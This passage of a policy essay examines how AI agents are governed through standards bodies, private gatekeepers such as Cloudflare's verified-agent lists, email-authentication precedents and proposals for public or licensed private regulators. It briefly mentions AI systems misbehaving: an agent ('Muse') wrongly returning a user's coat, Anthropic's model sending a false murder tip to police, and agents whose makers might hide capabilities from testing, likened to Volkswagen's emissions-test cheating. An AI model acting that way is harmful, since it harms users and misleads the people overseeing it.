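MCP and A2A show that competitors can settle on a message format within about two years. It is less clear that this has brought them closer to agreeing on how agents should behave.

Suppose the user's agent uses A2A to ask a travel agency's agent for a ticket, and that agent uses MCP to call the airline's booking tool. Each message follows its standard, but the airline may see only the travel agency's software, not who wanted the ticket. Trent argues that the user's identity usually disappears at this point. An existing standard called token exchange can produce a credential that names both the user and the agent acting for her. But whoever runs the gateway between the systems has to choose to use it, and a single shared account is easier to set up. With a shared account, the airline can't tell which traveller to ask when something goes wrong.

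Standards groups also tend to leave conduct to one another. The charter proposed in July excluded the security of agents' behaviour, and Altanai Bisht objected. Suresh Krishnan expected the group that maintains OAuth to handle what an agent is authorised to do. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that login credentials expire, and asked who would define a lasting owner for an agent, since an audit is of little use if nobody can identify the person responsible. The discovery group excludes the evaluation of trust, Web Bot Auth excludes reputation, and the AI preferences group excludes enforcement. These limits help each group finish its work. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. For rules of conduct, the gaps between groups are probably a bigger problem than the overlaps.

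A common format can still make a conduct rule easier to apply. If every agent used Poppy, a shop could write one rule requiring the user's approval before any return. With six formats, it would have to write the rule six times, and a careless provider could choose the format with the weakest version. This advantage is smaller while agents can also use the shop's ordinary website, where no format applies.

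Companies can also agree on conduct without a common format. Companies with quite different systems, including Target and Visa, have made customers responsible for their agents' mistakes. American Express has a card credential for agents much like its rivals', but it has promised to cover those mistakes.

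## Capture: when a few firms write or run the rules

A standard that everyone adopts ends fragmentation, but it also gives whoever controls it power over the people who depend on it. Capture means that a few interested parties control how a body makes or enforces its rules and use that control to their own advantage.

Economists developed the idea of capture to explain government regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million customers $2 a year and earns five companies $20 million each. Every company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated U.S. airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier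 to start since the board's creation in 1938.

Firms with a stake in the rules can also capture a private standards body. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the organisations that write international product standards and accounting rules. They found that seemingly technical decisions have winners and losers, and that the winners tend to be firms that hear about proposals early and have a national body that can present a unified position for them. In product standards, this favoured European firms over American ones, whose many standards bodies competed with each other.

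A few firms can also control a rule without changing its text, by running something everyone needs in order to use it. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023) describes a small group that can "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" an internet function. Anyone may run a mail server, for example, but the operators of the largest ones decide by their own criteria which messages count as spam. If they reject a small server's mail, its owner has little recourse. Nottingham concludes that open standards may be necessary to prevent this kind of control but can't do it alone.

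### Copy protection in the browser

By 2013 the W3C had taken up Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets a browser play copy-protected video. Until then, streaming services had relied on plugins, which users had to install separately. According to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard*, the specification's main editors worked or had worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

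The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a W3C member, objected because some laws prohibit breaking copy protection even for a legitimate purpose, such as looking for security flaws or adapting a video for people with disabilities. In an open letter, EFF said it had offered to drop its objection if members promised to use those laws only alongside some other legal claim, which would still let a studio sue people who pirated its films. The W3C's leaders rejected the offer. Its director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the remaining objections, which led to the first appeal against a director's decision in the W3C's history.

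The members then voted on the appeal. The W3C (2017) reported 108 votes for the standard, 57 against and 20 abstentions. Supporters were 58% of those who took part, but at most 27% of the W3C's more than 400 member organisations. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

EFF blamed the W3C's largest corporate members, but outsiders can't check how members voted. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) quotes EFF's complaint that votes are confidential by default and that the W3C had censured it for revealing even the rough proportions of an earlier vote.

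It is debatable whether this was capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on regulatory capture, argued that people allege it too easily. They wanted evidence that an industry had deliberately moved a rule away from the public interest. The W3C could reasonably argue that viewers gained something, because a browser protects people better than a plugin or a downloaded app. A vote against the standard would have changed little, because all the major browsers had implemented the interface by 2016. The rejected compromise is better evidence of capture. The promise would barely have limited studios in genuine piracy cases, and the W3C could have made it a condition of its endorsement. The people it would have protected, such as security researchers and viewers who need adapted video, had few votes.

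### Email before and after February 2024

Email has open standards for checking whether a message comes from the domain in its sender's address. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC, which Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and others introduced in 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. The owner can choose "none", which asks for no action, "quarantine", which usually means the spam folder, or "reject".

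These standards spread slowly, perhaps because senders do the work while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise receive forged messages. SPF's first specification dates from 2006, yet *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on only 56.5% of 12 million domains.

In October 2023 Google announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click and stay below a limit on spam complaints. Yahoo adopted similar rules, and both companies required a DMARC record.

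The rules gave senders a private reason to adopt the standards. Suppose a shop sends 200,000 marketing emails a month, 30% of them to Gmail, and each email brings in one cent on average. If Gmail refuses them, the shop loses $600 a month, so it is worth spending $1,000 once to set up authentication.

EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found DMARC records on 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023 and 47.7% in 2025. EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but Berezin's independent *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), which tracks a million popular domains, also finds a clear jump in adoption when the rules arrived. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's own figures, which show 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. No standards body had achieved a comparable change in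 the previous decade.

Google and Yahoo also set the minimum standard, accepting a DMARC policy of "none", which doesn't stop anyone from forging a domain. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024) reports that the vast majority of domains that joined in the rush stayed at "none". To move to "reject" safely, a company has to find every newsletter service and ticketing system that sends mail in its name, or it will lose legitimate messages. The new rules gave companies no reason to do this. By July 2026, only 46.9% of the domains with DMARC records in Berezin's data fully enforced a stricter policy. The Internet Society found a higher rate, 64%, among about 99,300 top domains.

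The two companies could change the terms whenever they liked, and senders had no vote. In November 2025 Gmail began to enforce its rules more strictly, permanently rejecting some messages, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Fewer organisations are running their own mail servers. Berezin finds that the share of popular mail-receiving domains that do so fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6% of these domains. The 2024 rules can't have caused most of this, because the decline began years earlier and the 5,000-message threshold exempts small senders from the strictest requirements. But spam filtering in general has made independent servers harder to run. Sean Kamath, who runs two for relatives, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marks their mail as spam.

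Email therefore supports both sides of the argument about gatekeepers. Two companies brought about a change that nobody else had managed, as Chrome did when it made certificate authorities log their certificates. But the two companies also stopped at the level of protection that suited them, and people who run their own servers are subject to filters they can't inspect.

### Who pays for the Agentic AI Foundation

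The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP and A2A, charges different dues for different amounts of influence. The table shows the dues it lists for companies that already belong to its parent, the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | Elects a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can propose and chair working groups |
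| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Can propose working groups, but has no vote |

There are eight Platinum places, and all are taken. NinjaTech AI, a start-up that joined the foundation, lists the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has one representative on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, Gold members had one board representative, from Shopify.

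The Agentic AI Foundation announced that Mozilla and NIST had joined in the autumn as Associates, a membership level without a vote. No Platinum member represents consumers, who bear most of the losses from agents' mistakes.

When the foundation launched, Melvin Carvalho called this a "pay for access model" on a W3C mailing list. Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. The foundation is also more open than its fees suggest. Anyone can watch its technical committee's meetings, any member can join a working group, and anyone can copy and change the software. When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the project's maintainers would continue to run it, so the board doesn't write the details of the protocol.

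The foundation's early work shows little sign of capture. In January 2026 it released MCP Apps, which lets a tool show charts and forms inside a chat window. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and a small developer can write one such tool that works in both ChatGPT and Claude. Small members have had trouble finding a way to contribute, though. Pineda (2026), in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own site, admits that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so "stayed foggy" for many members.

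The Platinum companies compete with one another, so they are unlikely to agree on a rule that favours one of them. They could more easily agree on a rule that suits them all, and most of them build models or agents. The foundation's working groups on identity, commerce and tracing agents' actions will deal with questions that divide agent providers from everyone else, such as how much of a log a provider must share. A standard that left sharing optional would suit most of the board, even without collusion.

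### Who writes the drafts on signing

The IETF has no votes for participants to pay for, and influence depends more on who has time to write drafts and attend meetings. Nottingham points out that the cost of taking part favours larger companies and that technical language keeps other people out.

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the main draft of Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing agents' requests. *DRAFT Charter*, an early proposal for the working group, suggested two starting documents, both with Meunier's name in the title. This is normal at the IETF, where the people who build something usually describe it first. The group now controls the draft's text, and Rescorla and Barnes have been free to promote their anonymous alternative.

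The proposed charter asked the group to pay particular attention to barriers facing new bots and ruled out new "choke points" around their identity. Under the version the IETF approved, the group only has to consider the added burden, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". It must also write about the effects on the openness of the web. The weaker wording still gives participants grounds to object to a design that needs one central verifier.

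Any site can check a signature without asking Cloudflare, so the protocol itself has no such bottleneck. But a site that knows who sent an agent still has to decide whether to admit it, and many sites leave that decision to the company that handles their traffic.

### Lists of verified agents

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and maintains lists of the bots and agents it recognises. Lee lists ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside products that Cloudflare classed as signed agents, in August 2025. Cloudflare put its own Browser Rendering, a remote browser that developers can use for agents, in the same category. It therefore decides how to classify products that compete with its own.

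Cloudflare has also used its lists to promote its protocol. Bots used to prove their identity to Cloudflare with network addresses, which staff had to check partly by hand. Cloudflare promised to prioritize applicants that signed their requests and to approve them faster. Google did much the same with email when it made access to its users depend on an open standard it had helped write.

Even a verifier used by a modest share of websites can affect many of an agent's errands, because one errand often involves several sites. Suppose an agent compares boots at five shops, and each shop independently has a 20% chance of using the same verifier. If all the verifier's customers blocked unlisted agents, at least one shop would block an unlisted agent on about 67% of such errands (1 − 0.8⁵). If a few verifiers with similar lists covered 40% of shops, the figure would be about 92%. The present effect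 must be smaller, because not every Cloudflare customer blocks unlisted agents.

Critics have objected to both Cloudflare's power and how it uses that power. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* accepts that abusive scraping is a real problem, but argues that Cloudflare's one-click tool for blocking AI crawlers relies on a proprietary network when it should use an open standard. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written for a community of agent developers, Nemethi (2025) thinks signatures are the right long-term approach but objects that the design makes Cloudflare both the arbiter and the gateway.

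Cloudflare's answer is a proposed registry format, a simple list of web addresses where sites can find agents' keys. Anyone could publish such a list and any site could import it, as many sites already do with lists of abusive network addresses. This would help if sites used several lists, but most small shops will probably accept whatever their security company selects, just as most of the new DMARC domains stayed on the weakest setting.

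The evidence on small agent makers is thin and consists mostly of opinions like Nemethi's. Cloudflare's list is not limited to closed products, since it includes Goose, open-source software that people can run on their own computers. But Goose comes from Block, a large payments company with a Platinum seat at the foundation. Cloudflare also worked out a way to register keys in bulk for customers of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. A developer who rents a browser from Amazon can therefore gain recognition with little effort, while one who runs an agent from a machine at home has to apply alone or go unrecognised. Organisations that gave up their own mail servers for Google and Microsoft faced a similar choice. If agents go the same way, independent ones may slowly disappear even if no one bans them.

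Nottingham suggests that intermediaries like these should take part only when one of the two sides has actively chosen them, and that they should see and control no more than their job requires. Cloudflare meets the first condition, since a website has to sign up. The second is harder to judge, because a company that blocks attacks for a site needs to see most of the site's traffic anyway.

### Whether a regulator would resist capture better

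A central regulator can also be captured, and the same companies would probably try to capture it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected the airline industry for about 40 years, shows how costly that can be. In the early 1970s, airlines that flew only within California, and so escaped the board's control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines on comparable routes. But the board's decisions were public, so economists could compare the fares and a Senate committee could hold hearings on them. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, against the wishes of most of the large carriers, and closed the board at the end of 1984.

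Email allows a more direct comparison, because a public authority also required the use of DMARC. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal civilian agencies one year to adopt a policy of "reject", according to CISA's *Enhance Email and Web Security*. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) reports that the security company Agari found 74% of 1,144 domains compliant by the deadline, while Valimail, which checked 1,315 domains a week earlier, found that half were. Agencies' use of DMARC at any level rose from about 14% to more than 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of cybersecurity rules in several countries.

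| | US government order | Google and Yahoo's rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Who had to comply** | Federal civilian agencies | Bulk senders anywhere |
| **DMARC policy required** | Reject | None |
| **Adoption before and after** | About 14% to 91% of agencies' domains in 18 months | 29.1% to 47.7% of popular domains from 2023 to 2025 |

The government demanded real protection and got much of it, whereas Google and Yahoo settled for a record that might do nothing. But the government had an easier task because it was giving orders to its own agencies, and many of the compliant domains didn't send email at all. It had no power over the newsletter companies and foreign shops that Google could apply its rules to immediately. The order also wasn't an attempt to regulate the email industry, so it provides little evidence about whether the industry would have captured a regulator that tried.

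The government's order also received more outside scrutiny than Google's rules. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) that many agencies had missed the order's requirements. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often consulted NIST only a week or two before issuing a directive. Google publishes statistics about its rules, but no outside auditor has the right to examine how it applies them or question its staff.

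None of this shows which risk is greater, and a regulator for AI agents might be much weaker than those auditors. The answer probably depends on how easily people can abandon a bad rule. If a few companies captured a message format, developers could switch to another or adapt the old one, as the browser makers did when they disagreed with the W3C about HTML. A captured regulator could make the bad format compulsory, so for formats, capture of a regulator seems the greater risk.

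For lists of verified agents, the risk of private capture seems greater, partly because the lists already exist. Competition between verifiers gives agent makers little protection, because websites choose the verifier and agent makers suffer from the verifier's mistakes. A shop may never notice the occasional sale it loses because a list is overcautious. The maker of a small agent would notice at once if its agent were left off, but it can't switch verifiers because it isn't the customer.

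## The case for a public authority and the replies to it

A public authority could hear appeals from the makers of small agents that private verifiers leave off their lists, who otherwise have nobody to appeal to. The wider case for a public authority rests on four premises: some harms fall on people outside every agreement, some breaches stay hidden from anyone without the power to inspect, private bodies can do little to an offender beyond excluding it, and agents may spread faster than norms can form. Each premise supports a public authority only if that authority would do better on the same point.

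### Harm to outsiders

Suppliers hurt by agents' price-fixing can sue under competition law, and a person injured by an agent can sue in an ordinary court. These remedies require public authority but not a regulator for agents.

Liability rules fail when there is nobody to sue. Reid and colleagues give the example of a market such as energy retail, where many households' agents look for the cheapest supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The surge leads it to raise its price, so the agents all leave for the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its own. Every agent has done what its user wanted, and no single agent caused the disruption. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the trade, and circuit breakers that pause trading when too many agents move together.

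Marketplaces could write such rules themselves, but one that pauses alone loses customers to the others. Stock exchanges ran into this problem on 6 May 2010, when a crash temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share values. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. The exchanges then proposed a common pause for individual shares, but they needed a regulator to apply it everywhere, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it that June.

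The premise therefore holds for diffuse harms, but it supports only a narrow power to approve or order a pause. In some cases a smaller change might be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that platform operators have no forum for stopping a cascade together and no legal cover for doing so. A law that let them act jointly would provide the legal cover without creating a regulator.

### Breaches that outsiders can't see

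In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the official limits allowed. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after US regulators had refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, it admitted that its software recognised the official test and cut emissions during it. Outsiders had found the discrepancy by themselves, but getting the explanation took a public authority with the power to withhold certification.

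Agents present the same difficulty. Reid and colleagues note that a single example can show that an agent has a capability, but no amount of testing can rule out a capability that its maker wants to hide.

The best reply is that private bodies can also demand inspections when they control something a firm wants. Card networks can require a shop that leaks card data to hire an investigator from an approved list, and insurers can make an audit a condition of cover. Some breaches can be detected without an inspection. For example, test purchases by an anonymous bot would reveal a shop that charges agents more than people.

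However, private inspectors look for conduct that harms them. A payment network has little reason to investigate a shop that overcharges agents, because the network earns a fee on the higher price. After Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip, the Philadelphia police had no right to search the company's transcripts, and the tip hadn't harmed any of the firms that could have put pressure on Anthropic. This premise holds up best of the four, but it doesn't necessarily require a central regulator, because a legislature could give particular outsiders a right of access. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give vetted researchers access to some data, although a national regulator does the vetting.

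### Sanctions beyond exclusion

Private bodies can do more than exclude firms. Card networks also charge penalties and move losses from one firm to another. Exclusion itself can be severe, as DigiNotar's bankruptcy showed.

Private sanctions do weaken against very large and very small targets. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, but when they lost confidence in the much larger Symantec in 2017, they took more than a year to withdraw trust from its certificates because a sudden ban would have broken a great many websites. A shop that depends on Muse's customers would have similar trouble banning Muse. Small targets are hard to sanction for a different reason. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each, so banning one agent has little effect on its owner.

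A public authority could fine a large company in proportion to its sales without cutting off its customers, and could order it to compensate people who never signed anything. The premise is correct to that extent. But an authority would find it just as hard to identify the owner of a disposable agent, and harder if the owner lived abroad.

### Agents that spread faster than norms

Norms for software can take a long time to settle. Robots.txt became a published standard 28 years after it was introduced, and Chrome began to require public logging of all new certificates almost five years after the IETF published the design. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026) that agents also act too fast for manual checks and periodic reviews.

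Both points count against regulators too, so the premise fails as an argument for a regulator. The EU has postponed its own logging requirements, and companies were signing agents' requests before the IETF formed a group on the subject.

The case for building shared infrastructure early is a better argument for public funding than for a public authority. Reid and colleagues expect this infrastructure to be much cheaper to build now than once agents have settled into habits without it. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections normal. Nobody issues widely trusted credentials to agents in the same way, and a commercial provider has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. They suggest that a standards body might do this with government funding, much as ARPA funded the development of TCP/IP.

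### One authority or several

Countries face a similar choice between one body and many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare the two using the history of trade, climate and other treaties. They define centralisation as putting an issue under a single umbrella body.

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
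| Cost of taking part | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the budgets of poorer countries |
| Speed and flexibility | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Wide membership against strict rules | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join |
| Choice of forum | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property between organisations until they reached the WTO |
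| Coordination | Either | Separate trade treaties did merge into the WTO, but only after decades |

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of a central body matter more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it can block better efforts while achieving little. Their evidence on capture supports both sides. A single body gives lobbyists one target, but only powerful parties can afford to send people to every meeting of a dozen bodies.

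The comparison is looser for agents, since a national regulator can issue orders to firms but an international body usually can't give orders to states. Their advice transfers more easily. They recommend tracking whether separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and organise themselves to fill gaps. Agent standards have done fairly well on coordination, with Agent2Agent absorbing its main rival, but badly on filling gaps, since no body has clearly taken over the questions of reputation, trust and enforcement that the IETF's groups left out.

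### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a middle course between a central regulator and no regulator. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and requires the regulated companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete on method. One might write rules and inspect companies, while another might use machine learning to sample a bank's transactions continuously. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw their licences. Their earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, chooses the outcome.

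Hadfield and Clark want to fix what they call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that governments lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI. The democratic deficit is that when governments leave the job to standards bodies, engineers employed by the affected companies make choices that belong to the public. Hadfield and Clark think more open committees would not solve the democratic deficit. Engineers could reasonably write boiler standards in the nineteenth century because everyone agrees that steamboat boilers shouldn't explode, but people don't agree on what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm.

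The distinction divides the rules for agents fairly clearly. A format for signing requests is like a standard screw thread, in that it matters little to the public which one wins. Whether the shopper or the provider pays when an agent buys the wrong boots is a question of who should bear a loss, and so far it has been settled in private terms.

A government might require providers of shopping agents to refund at least 95% of proven mistakes within ten days. Each provider would hire a licensed regulator with access to records that shops and users lack. The regulator could work in several countries by getting a licence in each, which would suit agents that buy across borders.

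The weak point of private regulation is that companies choose and pay their regulator, so a lenient one may win more business. Suppose leniency earns a private regulator an extra $1 million a year and its licence is worth $8 million. It has a financial reason to stay strict only if the government has more than a one-in-eight chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence. If leniency earns $4 million, the chance must exceed one in two. The government therefore still needs people who can judge the regulator's work, which brings back part of the technical deficit.

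Europe's rules for medical devices have a similar structure, and they have failed badly at least once. Manufacturers choose a private certifier from those that governments have approved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. Inspectors from the French health authority discovered the silicone in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it. The case supports the premise about inspection more than the use of private regulators, although the EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits.

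Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. That is a reason to look closely at who would design the licences, but the proposal would bind Anthropic more tightly than voluntary standards do.

### Private governance with a safe harbour

Other writers favour voluntary schemes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers. A certified developer would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The hope is that companies would accept demanding standards in return for legal certainty, and that the standards could change faster than statutes.

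A safe harbour attracts only companies that fear being sued. A provider that expects to pay $2 million a year in judgments has reason to spend up to that much on certification. But shopping agents' terms already leave consumers with most of the losses, so the provider of a shopping agent would gain little from the protection. It mainly fears lawsuits from outsiders, such as a company whose systems an agent breaks into. A safe harbour broad enough to cover those suits would take away outsiders' right to sue, which was the reply to the premise about them. The safe harbour might work better if the government first made providers liable for their agents' mistakes, then offered relief to those that met a standard.

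*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) relies on insurance, audits, purchasing and investors' due diligence to put a price on risk and so reward safer companies. It says these mechanisms could operate within regulatory markets, among other structures, and it allows for anything from self-governance to government mandates. All four mechanisms take little account of losses that a company can legally leave others to bear.

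### Distributed authority with people in charge

Almeida and colleagues also prefer several centres of authority, but they care more about having human inspectors than about who employs them. The usual proposals would use more software to register, license and monitor agents, which they think leaves steadily less room for human judgement. They want people to define and record each agent's objectives, so that responsibility can be traced to someone, and to lead the audits. Local experiments would adapt the rules to local problems, within a combination of national laws, professional standards and shared norms.

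The record of objectives would have helped in the dispute over the coat, where the word "boots" was the crucial evidence. Human-led audits are harder to reconcile with the proposal's own point about speed. Anthropic's search for serious incidents flagged far more transcripts than people could read. People could still decide what the software looks for, check a sample and investigate the worst cases, and that is probably the most that "human-led" can mean at this scale. The proposal also doesn't settle which centre prevails when two disagree, which Ostrom's nested layers were supposed to do.

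### What governments are doing instead

A central regulator is unlikely in the United States for now. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". US states and other countries can still act, and the federal government influences agents in other ways. A government can create a norm by proposing a rule that firms don't yet share, select one by backing an existing practice, or enforce one by penalizing violations.

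| Action | Status in December 2026 | Effect on norms |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agent standards and identity | Consultation finished, demonstration project planned | May select, doesn't enforce |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026, voluntary | Creates, doesn't enforce |
| Australia's report on multi-agent risks | Published in August 2026 | None directly |
| State purchasing | Logging rules in force for government systems | Selects, and enforces on suppliers |

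NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the agency's role as producing voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. In February the agency asked companies how to identify agents and what information an identity should carry, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which summarizes a talk on 10 November and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST staff have also begun a series of posts on agent identity. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

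The planned project would test existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, inside organisations. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. The project therefore leaves out the shop's problem with an unfamiliar agent. The government hasn't solved the internal problem in its own agencies. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

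Singapore's framework covers conduct in more detail. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, to test and monitor agents, and to tell users what the agents can do. It also states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the advice, so it will become a norm only if firms adopt it or courts begin to treat it as the measure of reasonable care.

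Australia's report, by Reid and colleagues, sets no rules and makes no policy recommendations. A government could use it as a list of jobs that voluntary coalitions may not be able to do, such as issuing and revoking identities across an open population of agents.

Purchasing has the most force of the four. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*, another law firm's guide, points out that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence purchasing standards, so a voluntary text can become compulsory for anyone who wants the contract. Government purchasing can also change what other customers get, as happened with security logs. A 2021 White House memorandum told federal agencies to keep most of these logs for 12 months in easily searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. In June 2023 the State Department, which had paid extra for detailed logs that many customers didn't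 have, used them to discover that hackers had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. Under pressure from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft announced the next month that it would give more customers such logs at no extra cost and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

A government could similarly require any agent it buys to produce receipts that the other party can check. A provider that had built the feature for one large customer could then offer it to everyone cheaply. But the contract would cover only the government's own agents, so Meta could sell a ministry a version with receipts and still leave them out of the Muse that returned the coat.
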